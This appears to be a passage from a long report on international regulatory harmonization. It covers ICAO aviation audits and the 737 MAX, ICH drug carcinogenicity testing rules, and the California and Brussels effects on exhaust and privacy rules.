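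Flying was already getting safer before ICAO's audits began, which makes it hard to tell how much the audits helped. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that the risk of dying per passenger boarding fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 1.3 million in 1988–1997, before the audits, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. It was one in 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk therefore fell by a factor of almost four over the two decades before the audits and a factor of six over the next two. The audits may have contributed to this faster decline.

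Barnett credits better technology, such as systems that warn pilots of a possible collision, along with training and the work of bodies like the FAA. ICAO also credits technology and oversight. The effects of the two are hard to separate, because an ICAO standard requires large airliners to carry collision-avoidance equipment. Engineers in a few countries invented the equipment, but the standard helped put it into aircraft everywhere else, so some of the apparent effect of technology is probably also an effect of harmonization.

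Barnett and Reig Torra also divided countries into three groups. The first includes the United States, the EU countries, Japan and China, the second includes Brazil, India, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand, and the third is the rest of the world. In 2018–2022 the risk in the first two groups was about one death per 80 million boardings. In the third it was 36.5 times as high as in the first, or roughly one in 2.2 million. Some gap was inevitable because the researchers grouped countries by their safety records.

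India, in the second group, is far poorer than Japan, but passengers in its group faced about the same risk, so a country does not have to be rich to have safe airlines. The second group also suggests that regulators' ratings do not directly measure danger, since Malaysia and Mexico both spent part of those five years in Category 2. A bad rating shows that a government may not notice or correct a problem, but a country can go years with weak oversight before that leads to a crash, particularly if its airlines have good safety departments.

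Taken together, the evidence makes it likely that oversight saves lives, but does not show how many. There is much stronger evidence that the aviation industry's safety costs did not set off a general race to the bottom, since flying became far safer while competition and traffic grew.

### When the trusted regulator is wrong

Audits and ratings mostly concern countries with weak regulators, but the strongest regulator, the FAA, also failed when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The jet had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down repeatedly because of a single faulty sensor. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA had delegated much of the design review to Boeing's own employees. A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

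Article 33 covers the certificate that each aircraft carries. A new design needs a separate approval, and regulators usually recognize one another's approvals under bilateral agreements. EASA and other regulators had reviewed parts of the MAX themselves but relied on the FAA for much of the rest, as those agreements intended. This normally saves money without reducing safety, since a dozen regulators repeating the same tests would probably learn little from most of them. With the MAX, a mistake in the United States therefore put passengers at risk in dozens of countries. Romano criticized the Basel banking rules on similar grounds, arguing that a shared system can spread one error everywhere.

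After the second crash, other regulators grounded the MAX without waiting for the FAA. China did so the next day and the European Union a day later, while the FAA still insisted that the jet was airworthy. The FAA grounded it on March 13, after most of the world had done so.

Other regulators also decided for themselves when the MAX could return to service. The FAA cleared a modified version to fly in November 2020, but EASA reviewed the flight controls itself and waited until January 2021. EASA also let pilots silence a false stall warning that had distracted the crews in both accidents, and it temporarily barred the jet from certain high-precision landings. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

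ICAO's audits could hardly have prevented this. Auditors check whether an authority has the laws, staff and procedures to certify an aircraft, but they don't redo the authority's engineering analysis. The protection came from regulators that had enough expertise to disagree with the FAA and the power to close their airspace to an aircraft regardless of its certification. Keeping that expertise means paying for some duplicate work. Few countries can afford to review a large jet in detail, so most still have to choose which foreign regulator to trust.

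### Who pays for oversight

Airlines and their passengers pay for equipment such as voice recorders. Replacing a recorder in an existing aircraft costs much more than choosing a better one for a new aircraft. The FAA estimated that retrofitting the whole American fleet of 23,273 aircraft would cost about $582 million for the recorders alone, at $25,000 each. It left the retrofit out of its 2026 rule, but Congress had already ordered one for the larger aircraft by 2030.

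Governments have to pay for inspectors, training, manuals and travel, either from taxes or from fees on the industry. Much of this cost is the same however few flights a country has. A small island state needs an aviation law, people who can judge an airline's maintenance, and a way to investigate accidents, but has very little traffic to charge for them. Governments also have to keep the inspectors they hire, and an inspector who can assess an airline's maintenance could probably work for the airline instead. ICAO recommends that governments offer pay and conditions good enough to keep qualified staff.

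ICAO's members acknowledged in 2001 that, without outside money and expertise, most developing countries, mainly in Africa, could not correct the problems auditors found. Aquilina cites the legal scholar Paul Stephen Dempsey, who argues that economic pressure cannot make a government comply if it lacks the resources. Banning such a country's airlines protects foreign passengers, but it also reduces the income that might have paid for better oversight. ICAO therefore offers training and technical assistance under a program called No Country Left Behind, on conditions that include continuing to make the corrections the country has promised. The backlog is still growing, as ICAO identified 2,862 new deficiencies in 2025 and closed 985.

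Countries can also share inspectors. East African and Pacific island states, among others, have set up regional bodies that do some of the work for their members, although each government remains legally responsible for the result. ICAO now assesses these bodies too, so that governments know which tasks they can safely hand over. The assessments are voluntary, and the regional bodies must pay for them. ICAO is planning a simpler fee system so that more of them can take part.

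## Drug-testing harmonization and whether it raised standards

A company cannot sell a new medicine in a country until that country's regulator approves it, so each regulator can insist on its own evidence. Before ICH, American, European and Japanese regulators often wanted different tests and paperwork for the same drug. Companies spent time and money repeating work, laboratories used more animals than they needed, and some patients waited longer for drugs already sold elsewhere. Hiroshi Onodera of Japan's drug regulator described these problems at a 2014 symposium reported in *Regulatory science*.

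Common rules can remove that waste, but they can also reduce testing everywhere at once. ICH's critics argue that this happened with tests of whether drugs cause cancer.

### How ICH writes a guideline

ICH started with six parties: the regulators and drug makers' associations of the United States, the European Union and Japan. Industry therefore had half the seats. Company scientists still help write the guidelines, partly because companies hold much of the test data and know how the tests work in practice.

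Work on an ICH guideline begins with a concept paper, followed by five steps. A group of experts from regulators and industry agrees on a draft (Step 1), and ICH's members endorse it and release it for public comment (Step 2). The experts then revise it (Step 3), and the regulators adopt the final version without a vote from industry (Step 4). Each regulator then puts it into effect at home (Step 5). ICH began revising its guideline on testing whether drugs cause cancer in 2012, released a draft in May 2021 and adopted the final text in August 2022. It took effect in the EU in March 2023, according to the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline S1B(R1) on testing for carcinogenicity of pharmaceuticals* (2022).

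The 2015 reform opened ICH to regulators from the rest of the world and to other industries that its guidelines affect, according to *ICH announces organisational changes*. China's regulator joined in 2017. To become a full member, a regulator must already apply at least the three ICH guidelines on testing a drug's shelf life, manufacturing its active ingredient and running clinical trials, as SBE News (2025) reported when Nigeria joined. ICH has also adopted a revision of the shelf-life guideline, according to RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon*.

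ICH's guidelines are recommendations, and unlike ICAO, ICH does not audit governments. It has less need to, because companies must show their test results to a regulator before they can sell a drug. A company that skips a recommended study must convince the regulator that the study was unnecessary, or lose access to the market.

### Two ways to save money

Suppose three regulators each require their own version of an animal study, and each version costs a drug company $3 million. If the regulators agree to accept a single study, the company spends $3 million instead of $9 million. Safety doesn't change as long as the shared study is as good as the ones it replaces.

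Suppose the regulators also agree to accept a shorter study that costs $1 million. The company saves another $2 million, this time because it tests less. Any of the regulators could have made that change alone. Whether patients are worse off depends on what the longer study would have found.

Of the $8 million the company has saved, only $6 million came from ending duplication. Regulators can also agree on a longer or stricter study than some of them required before, in which case a common rule can both save money and raise standards.

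### The long-term mouse study

Clinical trials are too short to show whether a drug causes cancer, which can take decades to develop. Companies therefore run animal tests on most drugs intended to be used for six months or more. Before ICH, they usually gave the drug to rats and mice for up to two years and then examined the animals for tumors.

Researchers and regulators disagree about how much there was to harmonize. Abraham and Ballinger (2012), in *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world*, argue that North America, Western Europe and Japan already had the same standards by the late 1970s, so ICH was reducing them. Van der Laan, Andersson and colleagues (2023), a group of European regulators, reply in *EMA commentary on the ICH guideline for testing for carcinogenicity of pharmaceuticals* that regions differed in important ways in applying the testing requirement. Both are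 probably right. ICH wrote separate guidelines on which drugs need cancer tests and what doses to use, where shared rules could prevent duplication. But all three regions already asked for long-term studies in two rodent species, as ICH acknowledged in S1B, its guideline on the choice of animals. Dropping one of these studies would change the content of the test.

The drug industry and European regulators wanted to drop the long-term cancer study in mice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused, arguing that the drugs most dangerous to people are those that cause cancer in more than one species, and that finding them requires testing more than one. In 1997 the two sides compromised on one long-term study, normally in rats, plus either another long-term study or a shorter test, such as a six-month study in mice genetically engineered to develop cancer quickly.

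ICH's *Testing for Carcinogenicity of Pharmaceuticals S1B(R1)* (2022), which reprints the 1997 text, gives the reasons for the change. Long-term studies are expensive and use many animals. Mice also develop liver tumors easily, which may have no bearing on people. Six surveys of drug data had found very few cases in which mouse tumors alone led a regulator to act. About twice as many compounds caused tumors only in rats as caused them only in mice.

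The same ratio can support the other side, since it means about a third of those compounds caused tumors only in mice. The consumer group Public Citizen objected to the draft on similar grounds. Its *HRG Comments on Draft Guideline On Testing for carcinogenicity of pharmaceuticals* (1996) listed 65 substances with clear evidence of causing cancer in mice but no comparable evidence in rats, though for 23 of them the rat results were doubtful rather than negative. The group wanted companies to keep running both long-term studies alongside any new short tests until someone had shown that the new tests predicted cancer better. It also pointed out that three of the six parties behind the proposal were industry associations.

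The 65 substances show that a rat study alone can miss results that scientists accept as evidence of cancer. But they can't be used to estimate how many dangerous medicines would reach patients, because Public Citizen took the substances from surveys of chemicals in general, and a substance that causes tumors in mice may be harmless to people at normal doses.

Van der Laan and colleagues argue that the FDA's case for testing in two species has a similar weakness. A chemical that damages DNA may well cause cancer in any animal, so a positive result in a second species is a warning. But many drugs that cause tumors in rodents act in other ways, such as by changing hormone levels. Some antipsychotics cause tumors in both rats and mice through the same effect on the body, so the second result adds little independent evidence about people.

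### Who tested the new mice

When ICH approved the engineered mice, nobody had validated them for testing whether drugs cause cancer. An industry-funded institute then organized a $35 million program to validate them. Thirty companies, mostly drug makers, provided the core funding, and all nine members of its steering committee came from industry.

The program tested 21 compounds, of which six were known to cause cancer in people. Some compounds were tested in several types of engineered mouse, so the six carcinogens produced 32 results. Of these, 17 (53 percent) correctly identified the carcinogen, nine missed it and six were unclear. The tests did much better on compounds that do not cause cancer in people, correctly clearing 82 percent of those that cause it in rodents and all of those that don't.

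Abraham and Ballinger see this as *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. They interviewed 53 people, including regulators and company scientists, between 2002 and 2010. Several said that industry's main concern was false alarms, which could stop a profitable drug, and a former senior FDA scientist said that regulators would have chosen different compounds. The FDA and EMA still accepted the results as reassuring. Britain's expert committee on cancer risks concluded that none of the engineered mice was a suitable replacement for the long-term mouse study.

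The 53 percent figure is not the detection rate of the 1997 rule, because companies still had to test the drug on rats for two years. A US government institute found that engineered mice did better when combined with such a study. The 32 results also come from only six compounds, so one that is hard to detect could account for several misses. However, the institute found that the engineered mice alone missed significantly more carcinogens than the old pair of long-term studies.

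Later experience gave the critics a stronger argument. The most popular engineered mouse lacked one copy of p53, a gene that helps suppress tumors. By the mid-2000s, companies had submitted results from this mouse for 22 drugs to the FDA and EMA, and 21 were negative. The one positive result, submitted to the FDA, led to that drug's withdrawal from the market. Most of the 16 drugs with negative results at the FDA had caused tumors in rats and tested positive for genetic damage in the laboratory. The rat tumors may have been irrelevant to people, but regulators also suspected that the mouse test was missing carcinogens. They asked companies to use 25 animals of each sex at each dose instead of 15, still only half as many as in a long-term study. Companies eventually settled on a different engineered mouse, rasH2.

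Abraham and Ballinger favor capture as the explanation, rather than regulators learning as the evidence came in, because the weaknesses were visible by the end of the validation program, years before regulators acted. They acknowledge that the FDA was less captured than its European counterparts, since it had refused to drop the second species. Their evidence about who controlled the validation is stronger than their evidence about motives, because a regulator that sincerely thought the old mouse study was useless would also have welcomed a cheaper one.

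Companies gained little from the cheaper test. People in the industry and government estimated that it saved 30 to 50 percent of the cost of a mouse study, or about $750,000 per drug. An extra year of sales under patent could be worth a billion dollars for a best-selling drug, but switching to a six-month mouse study could seldom save a year because the company still had to wait for the two-year rat study. The next reform allowed some companies to skip the rat study as well.

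### Predicting the rat study

By 2011, researchers had compared the results of shorter tests with those of two-year rat studies for 182 drugs from 13 companies. The two-year studies found no tumors for 82 percent of the drugs that had caused no suspicious tissue changes in rats within about six months, did not disturb hormones and did not damage genes. The researchers judged that the tumors found for the remaining 18 percent were of doubtful relevance to people.

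These researchers already had the results of the long-term studies, which makes it easy to find a rule that fits. ICH therefore organized a prospective study, in which companies had to make their predictions first. EMA's *ICH guideline S1* (2016) set out the design. While a rat study was planned or under way, the company wrote a document predicting the result, without using interim results, and saying whether the study was worth doing. One regulator removed the names of the company and the drug and shared the document with the others, and each made its own judgment. No company was excused from a rat study during the experiment, so every prediction could be checked. The regulators assessed the tumor results without seeing the predictions, then compared the two.

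*ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024) reported the outcome. Companies submitted 49 documents, and 45 drugs from 22 companies had complete results. Regulators from the United States, the EU and Japan took part from the start, and Canada and Switzerland joined later. The table compares the predictions with what happened to the rats. If regulators disagreed with one another about a drug, the table lists it in the category its company chose.

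| Prediction | Drugs | No tumors from the drug | Unclear | Tumors from the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to cause cancer in people | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Uncertain, so the rat study is useful | 18 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Likely to cause tumors in rats, but not in people | 12 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Unlikely to cause cancer in either | 12 | 9 | 2 | 1 |

Companies had argued that the rat study was unnecessary for 31 drugs because the risk to people was low. The regulators all accepted that argument for 12 of the drugs, disagreed about another 12, and all rejected it for seven. A company that wants to sell in all five markets must run the study if even one regulator requires it, so the researchers estimated that companies could avoid 12 of 45 rat studies, or 27 percent.

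The most worrying result was the one drug in the bottom row that caused tumors. It gave rats uterine cancer at doses not far above those for patients. A six-month study had already found that the drug greatly increased the weight of the uterus, but neither the company nor the regulators had recognized this as a warning. Regulators now treat such a change as a possible risk factor. Twelve predictions with one miss are too few to show that such misses are rare, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 percent to almost 40 percent.

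The companies also chose which drugs to submit, and ICH had particularly encouraged them to submit ones for which they thought the rat study was unnecessary. The 45 may therefore not be typical. The FDA alone received 145 compounds with cancer studies between 2013 and 2017, according to van der Laan and colleagues. The saving across all drugs could be well below 27 percent, or above it if companies learn to submit better evidence.

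The experiment measured how well experts could predict tumors in rats, but the regulators' main argument for reform is that rat tumors are often a poor guide to cancer in people. For drugs expected to cause tumors only in rats, the experts frequently predicted the wrong tumors or none of those that appeared. Some of these tumors appeared only at very high doses, and Bourcier and colleagues were not very concerned because they judged that none indicated a danger to people. That judgment may be correct, but it rests on knowledge of how the drugs work, and the experiment could not test it.

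### From two long-term studies to none

The new part of the guideline, adopted in 2022, lets a company skip the two-year rat study if other evidence already gives a sufficiently clear answer. The evidence covers six subjects:

- what the drug is designed to act on in the body
- what else it acts on
- tissue changes in earlier animal studies
- effects on hormones
- genetic damage
- effects on the immune system

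If the evidence leaves the risk to people uncertain, the company should still run the rat study. A company that wants to skip it should consult the regulator first.

In most cases the company must still run a mouse study, usually a six-month one. The EU's regulators opposed this requirement during the consultation, but it was kept. They consider rats more relevant than mice and saw little sense in requiring a mouse study after dropping the rat study.

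Drugs for long-term use once went through two-year studies in both rats and mice, but since a 2022 ICH change, some can reach the market without either. *Reshaping the carcinogenic risk assessment of medicines* (Abraham and Reed, 2003) had already argued that ICH was speeding up drug development at the expense of safety standards, and the 2022 change continued in that direction. Van der Laan and colleagues insist that the change in no way compromises long-term safety. They have a point that regulators now examine how a drug works more closely than the 1997 rule required, although two of them served on the ICH group that wrote the change.

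The new approach depends more on judgment than the old one. Bassan, Steigerwalt and colleagues, most of whom work for drug companies or as consultants, acknowledge in *Developing a pragmatic consensus procedure supporting the ICH S1B(R1) weight of evidence* (2024) that weighing evidence this way can be subjective and open to bias. They propose a standard procedure and format to make the reasoning easier to check. Judgment also makes harmonization harder to maintain. Five regulators can easily agree that everyone must run a two-year study, but in the prospective study they disagreed on half of the 24 drugs for which at least one regulator would have waived that requirement.

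### Meeting in the middle

Before testing a drug on people for long periods, companies give it to dogs or other non-rodents to find out which organs it harms. The FDA generally wanted 12 months of such data for drugs meant for long-term use, while European rules accepted six. Some companies ran both studies. In 1998 ICH settled on nine months for most of these drugs, after its experts reviewed cases with both six- and 12-month results. They concluded that a nine-month study would have, or could have, revealed the problems that appeared only in the 12-month study.

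The American standard for dog studies therefore fell from 12 months to nine. The European standard rose from six months to nine on paper, but EU law continued to accept six-month studies. Although nine is the average of the old standards, the longest dog study for a drug sold in both markets fell from 12 months to nine. Companies had already needed 12 months of data on these drugs for the FDA, and European patients had benefited from that longer study too.

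Other rules still differed by region, including which animal studies regulators wanted before women who could become pregnant joined a trial (ICH 2000). Japan wanted studies of both female fertility and harm to the fetus completed before any such trial. The EU wanted the fetal study before the first trials and the fertility study before the large final ones. The United States allowed these women into early, closely monitored trials without either study, provided they used effective birth control and took pregnancy tests. ICH promised to keep working on these differences.

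A shorter test can also be more reliable. Japan had usually required a male fertility study in animals before men could join a trial. Researchers then found that carefully examining the reproductive organs of rats after two weeks on a drug detected harm more reliably than a fertility study. Japan switched to requiring the two-week study before the first trials, and companies had to complete the fertility study before the large final trials.

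### Rules for trials on people

ICH's guideline on *good clinical practice* (E6), which dates from 1996, sets rules for how companies and doctors run trials. An independent committee must approve the trial's ethics, volunteers must give informed consent in writing, and the company must check that doctors report results accurately. Regulators can refuse to rely on a trial that breaks these rules.

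Some countries clearly raised their drug-testing standards. Japan had allowed oral consent under its earlier code, but in 1997 it made written consent and closer monitoring legal requirements. The EU later wrote good clinical practice into law as well. The change was smaller in the United States, which already had similar rules. New ICH members must apply the E6 guideline, so it can also raise standards in countries that had weaker rules when they decided to join.

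Stricter rules made trials more expensive. Academic researchers complained that E6 demanded too much paperwork from simple trials of familiar drugs, and companies often checked every entry in a patient's file against the hospital's records. A 2016 revision encouraged companies to concentrate on the errors most likely to harm patients or distort the results. The third version, E6(R3), which ICH adopted in January 2025, ties the amount of checking more closely to the risk. In 2026 ICH added an annex on trials that collect data from a wider range of sources, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*. It covers decentralized trials, in which patients can take part from home, and pragmatic trials, which test drugs in ordinary medical care.

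The later versions let companies check some data less than they used to, but are not necessarily weaker. A company that stops checking thousands of harmless entries can spend more time looking for signs that a doctor has invented patients or missed a serious side effect.

### The missing evidence on patients

There seem to be no good estimates of how much ICH as a whole has shortened launch delays or reduced the cost of trials. Comparing launch dates before and after 1990 would not isolate its effect. The United States began charging companies fees in 1992 to pay for faster reviews, and the EU created EMA in 1995. Both changes could have brought drugs to market sooner without ICH. The delays that helped motivate the common guidelines also persisted. In the mid-2000s, the Japanese government estimated that new drugs still reached Japan about two and a half years later than the United States.

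There also appears to be no study that establishes whether ICH's guidelines led to more or fewer harmful drugs on the market. Counting the drugs that regulators later withdrew would not answer this, because withdrawals can rise when regulators get better at noticing harm. Cancer is especially hard to trace to a drug because it is common among people who have never taken the drug and may appear years after a patient stops taking it.

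Harmonization makes it harder to tell whether standards rose. The main regulators changed the rule on long-term mouse studies together, so researchers have no similar market under the old rule to use for comparison. If Europe had dropped the study and the United States had kept it, researchers could have looked for drugs that one regulator rejected and the other approved, and then followed the patients. Romano made a similar point about banking rules.

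Researchers could still use national health records to compare cancer rates among patients taking drugs approved with and without a long-term mouse study. They would have to separate the drugs' effects from those of the illnesses being treated, and follow very large numbers of people for decades. That follow-up has barely begun for drugs approved without a two-year rat study under the 2022 guideline.

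## How large markets pull foreign rules upward

ICH's regulators had to agree before they could change a test, but the government of a large market can sometimes change what foreign companies do without any such agreement, because those companies want to sell there.

Both the California effect and the Brussels effect begin this way. David Vogel, a political scientist, mainly asked whether other governments then adopt the same rule. Anu Bradford, a law professor, also asks whether companies start following it in countries that never adopted it, and either change can happen without the other.

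### Why exporters ask for stricter rules at home

Vogel described the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2010) explains the effect in three steps. A large, rich country sets a strict product rule and turns away imports that break it. Foreign exporters redesign their products to comply. They then ask their own governments to adopt the same rule.

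The third step is surprising, because companies usually resist costly rules. Suppose a carmaker exports to a country that requires a $200 catalytic converter, but its home country doesn't. Building a second version without the converter would cost it $10 million a year. If it sells 40,000 cars a year at home, fitting them all with converters costs only $8 million, so it builds one version. Its cars now cost $200 more to make than those of a local rival that doesn't export. A home law requiring converters would put the same cost on the rival, which may also have no experience building such cars.

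If the company sells 100,000 cars at home, fitting converters to all of them costs $20 million. It will probably keep making two versions, and it has less reason to want the law.

In the 1980s, German carmakers exported heavily to the United States and already built cars that met its stricter exhaust limits. When acid rain became a political issue in Germany, these companies had little to fear from their government's campaign for tighter limits across the European Community. The new limits gave them an advantage over some of their European rivals, at least for a while.

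Vogel wrote about companies lobbying for rules like California's elsewhere. People often tell a simpler story, in which carmakers build every American car to California's standard because making two versions costs too much. Frankenreiter (2022) points out in *Cost-Based California Effects* that Vogel did not claim this.

### Car exports and exhaust limits

Perkins and Neumayer tested Vogel's theory on up to 147 countries, excluding rich countries and EU members. They graded each country's exhaust limits for new gasoline cars from 0 (weaker than the EU's 1992 standard) to 4 (equal to its 2005 standard). They then scored each country by multiplying the value of its exports of cars and parts to each foreign market by that market's grade and adding up the results. A country that sells $2 billion worth to a market graded 4 and $1 billion worth to a market graded 1 scores 9. If both markets were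 graded 1, it would score 3.

Countries with higher export scores in 2003–2007 tended to have stricter limits in 2008. An increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with 90.2 percent higher odds of having a limit one grade stricter, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 66 percent. The same increase in foreign investment in the country's car industry was associated with 44.7 percent higher odds. Both results control for income and the number of cars on the road.

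Countries that export many cars may have stricter limits for another reason, such as better engineers. Perkins and Neumayer therefore also tracked countries from 1993 to 2008. When a country's export score rose, its own limits tended to be stricter the following year. The link with foreign investment disappeared in this test, although the investment data had many gaps.

This is good evidence that exhaust laws spread along export routes. It is weaker evidence for Vogel's third step, since a government might copy its trading partners without any lobbying from exporters. Grading the laws also doesn't measure how well governments enforce them.

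Carmakers often use the same basic engine in several countries but fit cheaper catalytic converters where the rules allow, rather than selling their cleanest cars everywhere. Advanced engines also need cleaner fuel, and oil companies rarely upgrade their refineries to supply it until a government makes them. A carmaker that wants to sell its export model at home may therefore need the government to require cleaner fuel before the car will run reliably.

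### Bradford's five conditions

In *Exporting Standards*, Bradford (2014) listed five conditions under which one government's rule can become the rule that companies follow worldwide. She thought the EU met these conditions more often than any other government.

1. **Market size.** Foreign companies must have more to lose by giving up the market than by complying. When Bradford wrote, the EU had about 500 million consumers and an economy of about $17 trillion.
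2. **Regulatory capacity.** The government needs experts to write the rules and the power to fine or exclude companies that break them. An economy can grow large long before its regulators can do this.
3. **Strict rules.** A company that meets the strictest rule will usually meet the looser ones too, so only the strictest has any pull.
4. **Immobile targets.** Consumers in Europe will mostly stay there, so companies can't avoid a rule about what they buy. A tax on financial transactions is easier to escape, because traders can move their business to another financial center.
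5. **Indivisible production.** Companies must find it impossible, or too expensive, to follow different rules in different places.

The first four conditions make foreign companies comply when they sell in Europe. Without the fifth, they have no reason to comply anywhere else.

Production can be indivisible for several reasons. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell. Both were American companies and US regulators had allowed the deal, but they couldn't merge in America alone. With chemicals the reason is usually cost. REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals law, applies to every company selling chemicals there. Dow announced that all its production would comply, wherever it was sold. Revlon, Unilever and L'Oréal reformulated all their products, and Estée Lauder used a single safety standard for 95 percent of its production.

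These cases show that companies sometimes follow EU rules worldwide, but the large companies that announce this may not be typical. Frankenreiter notes that most of the evidence for such effects is anecdotal.

Bradford calls a worldwide change in companies' conduct the *de facto* Brussels effect. If foreign governments then write the EU's rule into their own law, often because exporters ask them to, she calls this the *de jure* Brussels effect. In her view the first often happens without the second. She therefore expects the stricter power to win when the great powers disagree, if all five conditions hold, whereas Drezner expected rival standards.

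She also argued that foreign governments can do little about it, but one of her examples suggests otherwise. The EU required airlines to hold permits for all emissions from any flight to or from its airports, even though only 9 percent of the emissions on a flight from San Francisco to London occur in EU airspace. The airlines could hardly divide the flight, but after the United States, China, India and others objected, the EU suspended the requirement for flights to and from countries outside Europe, and it has exempted most of them ever since.

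### A privacy law and websites in two versions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It limits how companies collect personal data and gives people rights such as having their data deleted. It covers companies based in the EU, and foreign companies when they serve or track people there. The law doesn't apply when an American visits an American website from home, so any change in how the site treats that visitor could be a sign of the Brussels effect.

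Google and Facebook both rewrote their privacy policies for users everywhere, so the GDPR seemed to have a strong effect outside Europe. To check whether other companies did the same, Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from late 2017 to October 2019. He scored a sample of them by hand on nine GDPR requirements. By October 2018, 52 of the 150 American sites in the sample met more than half of the requirements for European customers, but only 10 of those did so for American customers.

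Amazon changed the privacy policies on its European sites but not on its American one. Pinterest showed everyone the same text but gave some of the rights only to Europeans. Facebook used one policy worldwide, but WhatsApp, which it owned, kept separate ones. If Facebook had used a single policy to avoid the cost of having two, WhatsApp would probably have done the same. Frankenreiter suggests that some companies may instead have wanted good publicity or a reputation for privacy.

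A company may treat data differently from what its privacy policy says. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, came closer to measuring conduct by recording which other companies' servers a browser contacted when it opened a website, for example to load an advertisement or count the visit. They covered more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. After the GDPR took effect, the sites contacted fewer outside companies, even when both the site and its audience were outside the EU and the law did not apply.

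The two studies are compatible, because a site can drop a few advertising services without giving its visitors any new rights. Peukert and colleagues also found larger changes on less popular sites. A small site may find it cheaper to remove a tracker for everyone than to run a separate European version, as Bradford's fifth condition would predict. It was also hard to tell at first which sites the law covered, so some owners may have been unsure whether it applied to them. The number of outside contacts fell immediately and then resumed its long-term growth, but the number that placed tracking cookies stayed lower.

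By 2025, large websites could treat Europeans differently from other visitors. In January of that year, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, visited the same 525 globally popular sites from ten countries. On average, the sites made 50.5 percent fewer connections to trackers when the visit came from Germany or Spain than when it came from outside the EU. The researchers could compare cookie banners, which ask permission to track visitors, on 420 of the sites. Of these, 119 (28 percent) showed a banner in all ten countries, 97 showed none anywhere, and 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain.

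Yu and colleagues call the 28 percent a moderate Brussels effect, but it may be an overestimate. Several of the other countries have their own consent laws, and a banner can offer less protection outside Europe. In a smaller test of 36 sites, German visitors who ignored the banner encountered 48.5 percent fewer trackers than those who accepted it, compared with only 21.1 percent fewer for visitors in California. *RegTrack*, another study from 2026, found that on sites without a banner, visitors' browsers contacted 8 to 10 advertising and tracking domains in the EU and 37 to 58 elsewhere.

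Bradford wrote in 2014 that Google had to apply EU privacy standards worldwide because it could not easily separate European data, but that new technology might remove such difficulties. It has since done so for many websites, and Yu and colleagues conclude that EU law now acts mainly as a "Brussels shield" that protects people in Europe much more than anyone else.

### Laws that spread without the conduct

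Foreign governments have followed the EU more closely than foreign websites have. According to *Identifying global privacy laws, relevant DPAs*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the GDPR strongly influenced the first comprehensive privacy laws of Brazil, Thailand, China, Saudi Arabia and India. By March 2025, 172 countries had data privacy laws (Greenleaf, 2025, *172 countries with data privacy laws*). An average of 5.4 countries a year have passed their first such law since 2020, compared with 3.3 a year since Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. The GDPR may have contributed to the faster pace, but countries had been passing privacy laws for 45 years before it took effect.

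Governments have reasons to copy the GDPR besides lobbying by their companies. CEPA, a think tank that tracks these laws, mentions shared concerns about privacy and the wish to keep data flowing to and from Europe. Under EU law, companies can more easily send personal data to countries whose protections the EU judges adequate. In December 2024, Albania passed a law openly modeled on the GDPR. It is also trying to join the EU, whose members must adopt EU law. In these cases the EU offers something in return for a matching law, so the size of its market only partly explains the copying.

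Bradford expected companies to change their conduct first and their governments to change the law afterward, which would make the new law easy to put into practice. With privacy, the law has often changed first. South Korea's law requires consent much as the GDPR does. Yet when Yu and colleagues visited 525 sites popular in South Korea, 75.9 percent connected to at least one tracker and only 1.8 percent showed a cookie banner. Enforcement probably explains much of the difference. By March 2026, EU regulators had fined companies 833 times, for a total of about €3 billion, for using people's data without a proper legal basis. South Korea had penalized Meta, Facebook's parent company, but had brought few cases against ordinary websites.

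### Where the pull is weak

A company can easily follow different labor rules in different countries. It can pay the legal minimum wage in France and a much lower one in Vietnam without changing the shirts it makes. The EU's labor rules therefore apply to a foreign company's European workplaces but not to its factories elsewhere. Factory pollution rules are similar, and companies may even respond to them by moving production abroad.

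The evidence on process rules is mixed. Perkins and Neumayer cite one study in which developing countries more open to trade limited sulfur and nitrogen pollution earlier, but they also cite studies of 24 mostly European countries in which trade had little clear effect on environmental policy. Within the United States, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, found that California had at best a minor influence on how much industries in other states spent on pollution control between 1977 and 1994. This is consistent with Vogel's account of cars, because the total includes spending by factories and power plants, whose owners gain no access to California's market by cleaning up.

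Private buyers can sometimes hold foreign factories to standards that governments can't impose. ISO 14001 is a voluntary standard for how a company manages its effects on the environment. An outside auditor can certify that a factory meets it, and a foreign customer can ask for the certificate before placing an order. Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, studied 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged companies to adopt the standard if it was already common in their country's main export markets.

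ISO 14001 requires a company to have a system for managing pollution, but it doesn't limit the company's emissions. *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (Potoski and Prakash, 2014) found that the standard's effectiveness depends on how strict a country's own regulations are. The number of certificates in a country is therefore a poor measure of how clean its factories are.

The pull is also weak when a company sells mostly in lax markets. American carmakers sold almost no cars in the EU, so the EU's rule on recyclable parts and toxic metals in scrapped cars had little effect on them. Korean and Japanese carmakers, which sold many cars in Europe, had to adapt.

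### Do strict rules spread because they protect producers?

Critics of the EU argue that it exports its rules to protect its own companies. As Czech president, Václav Klaus called demands for universal social rights a disguised attempt to shield expensive producers from cheaper foreign labor. Bradford replies that the EU writes most of its rules to create a single market at home, and that their influence abroad is largely a by-product. But she accepts that European companies want their foreign competitors to face the same costs. The EU openly gave this as a reason for including foreign airlines in its emissions scheme.

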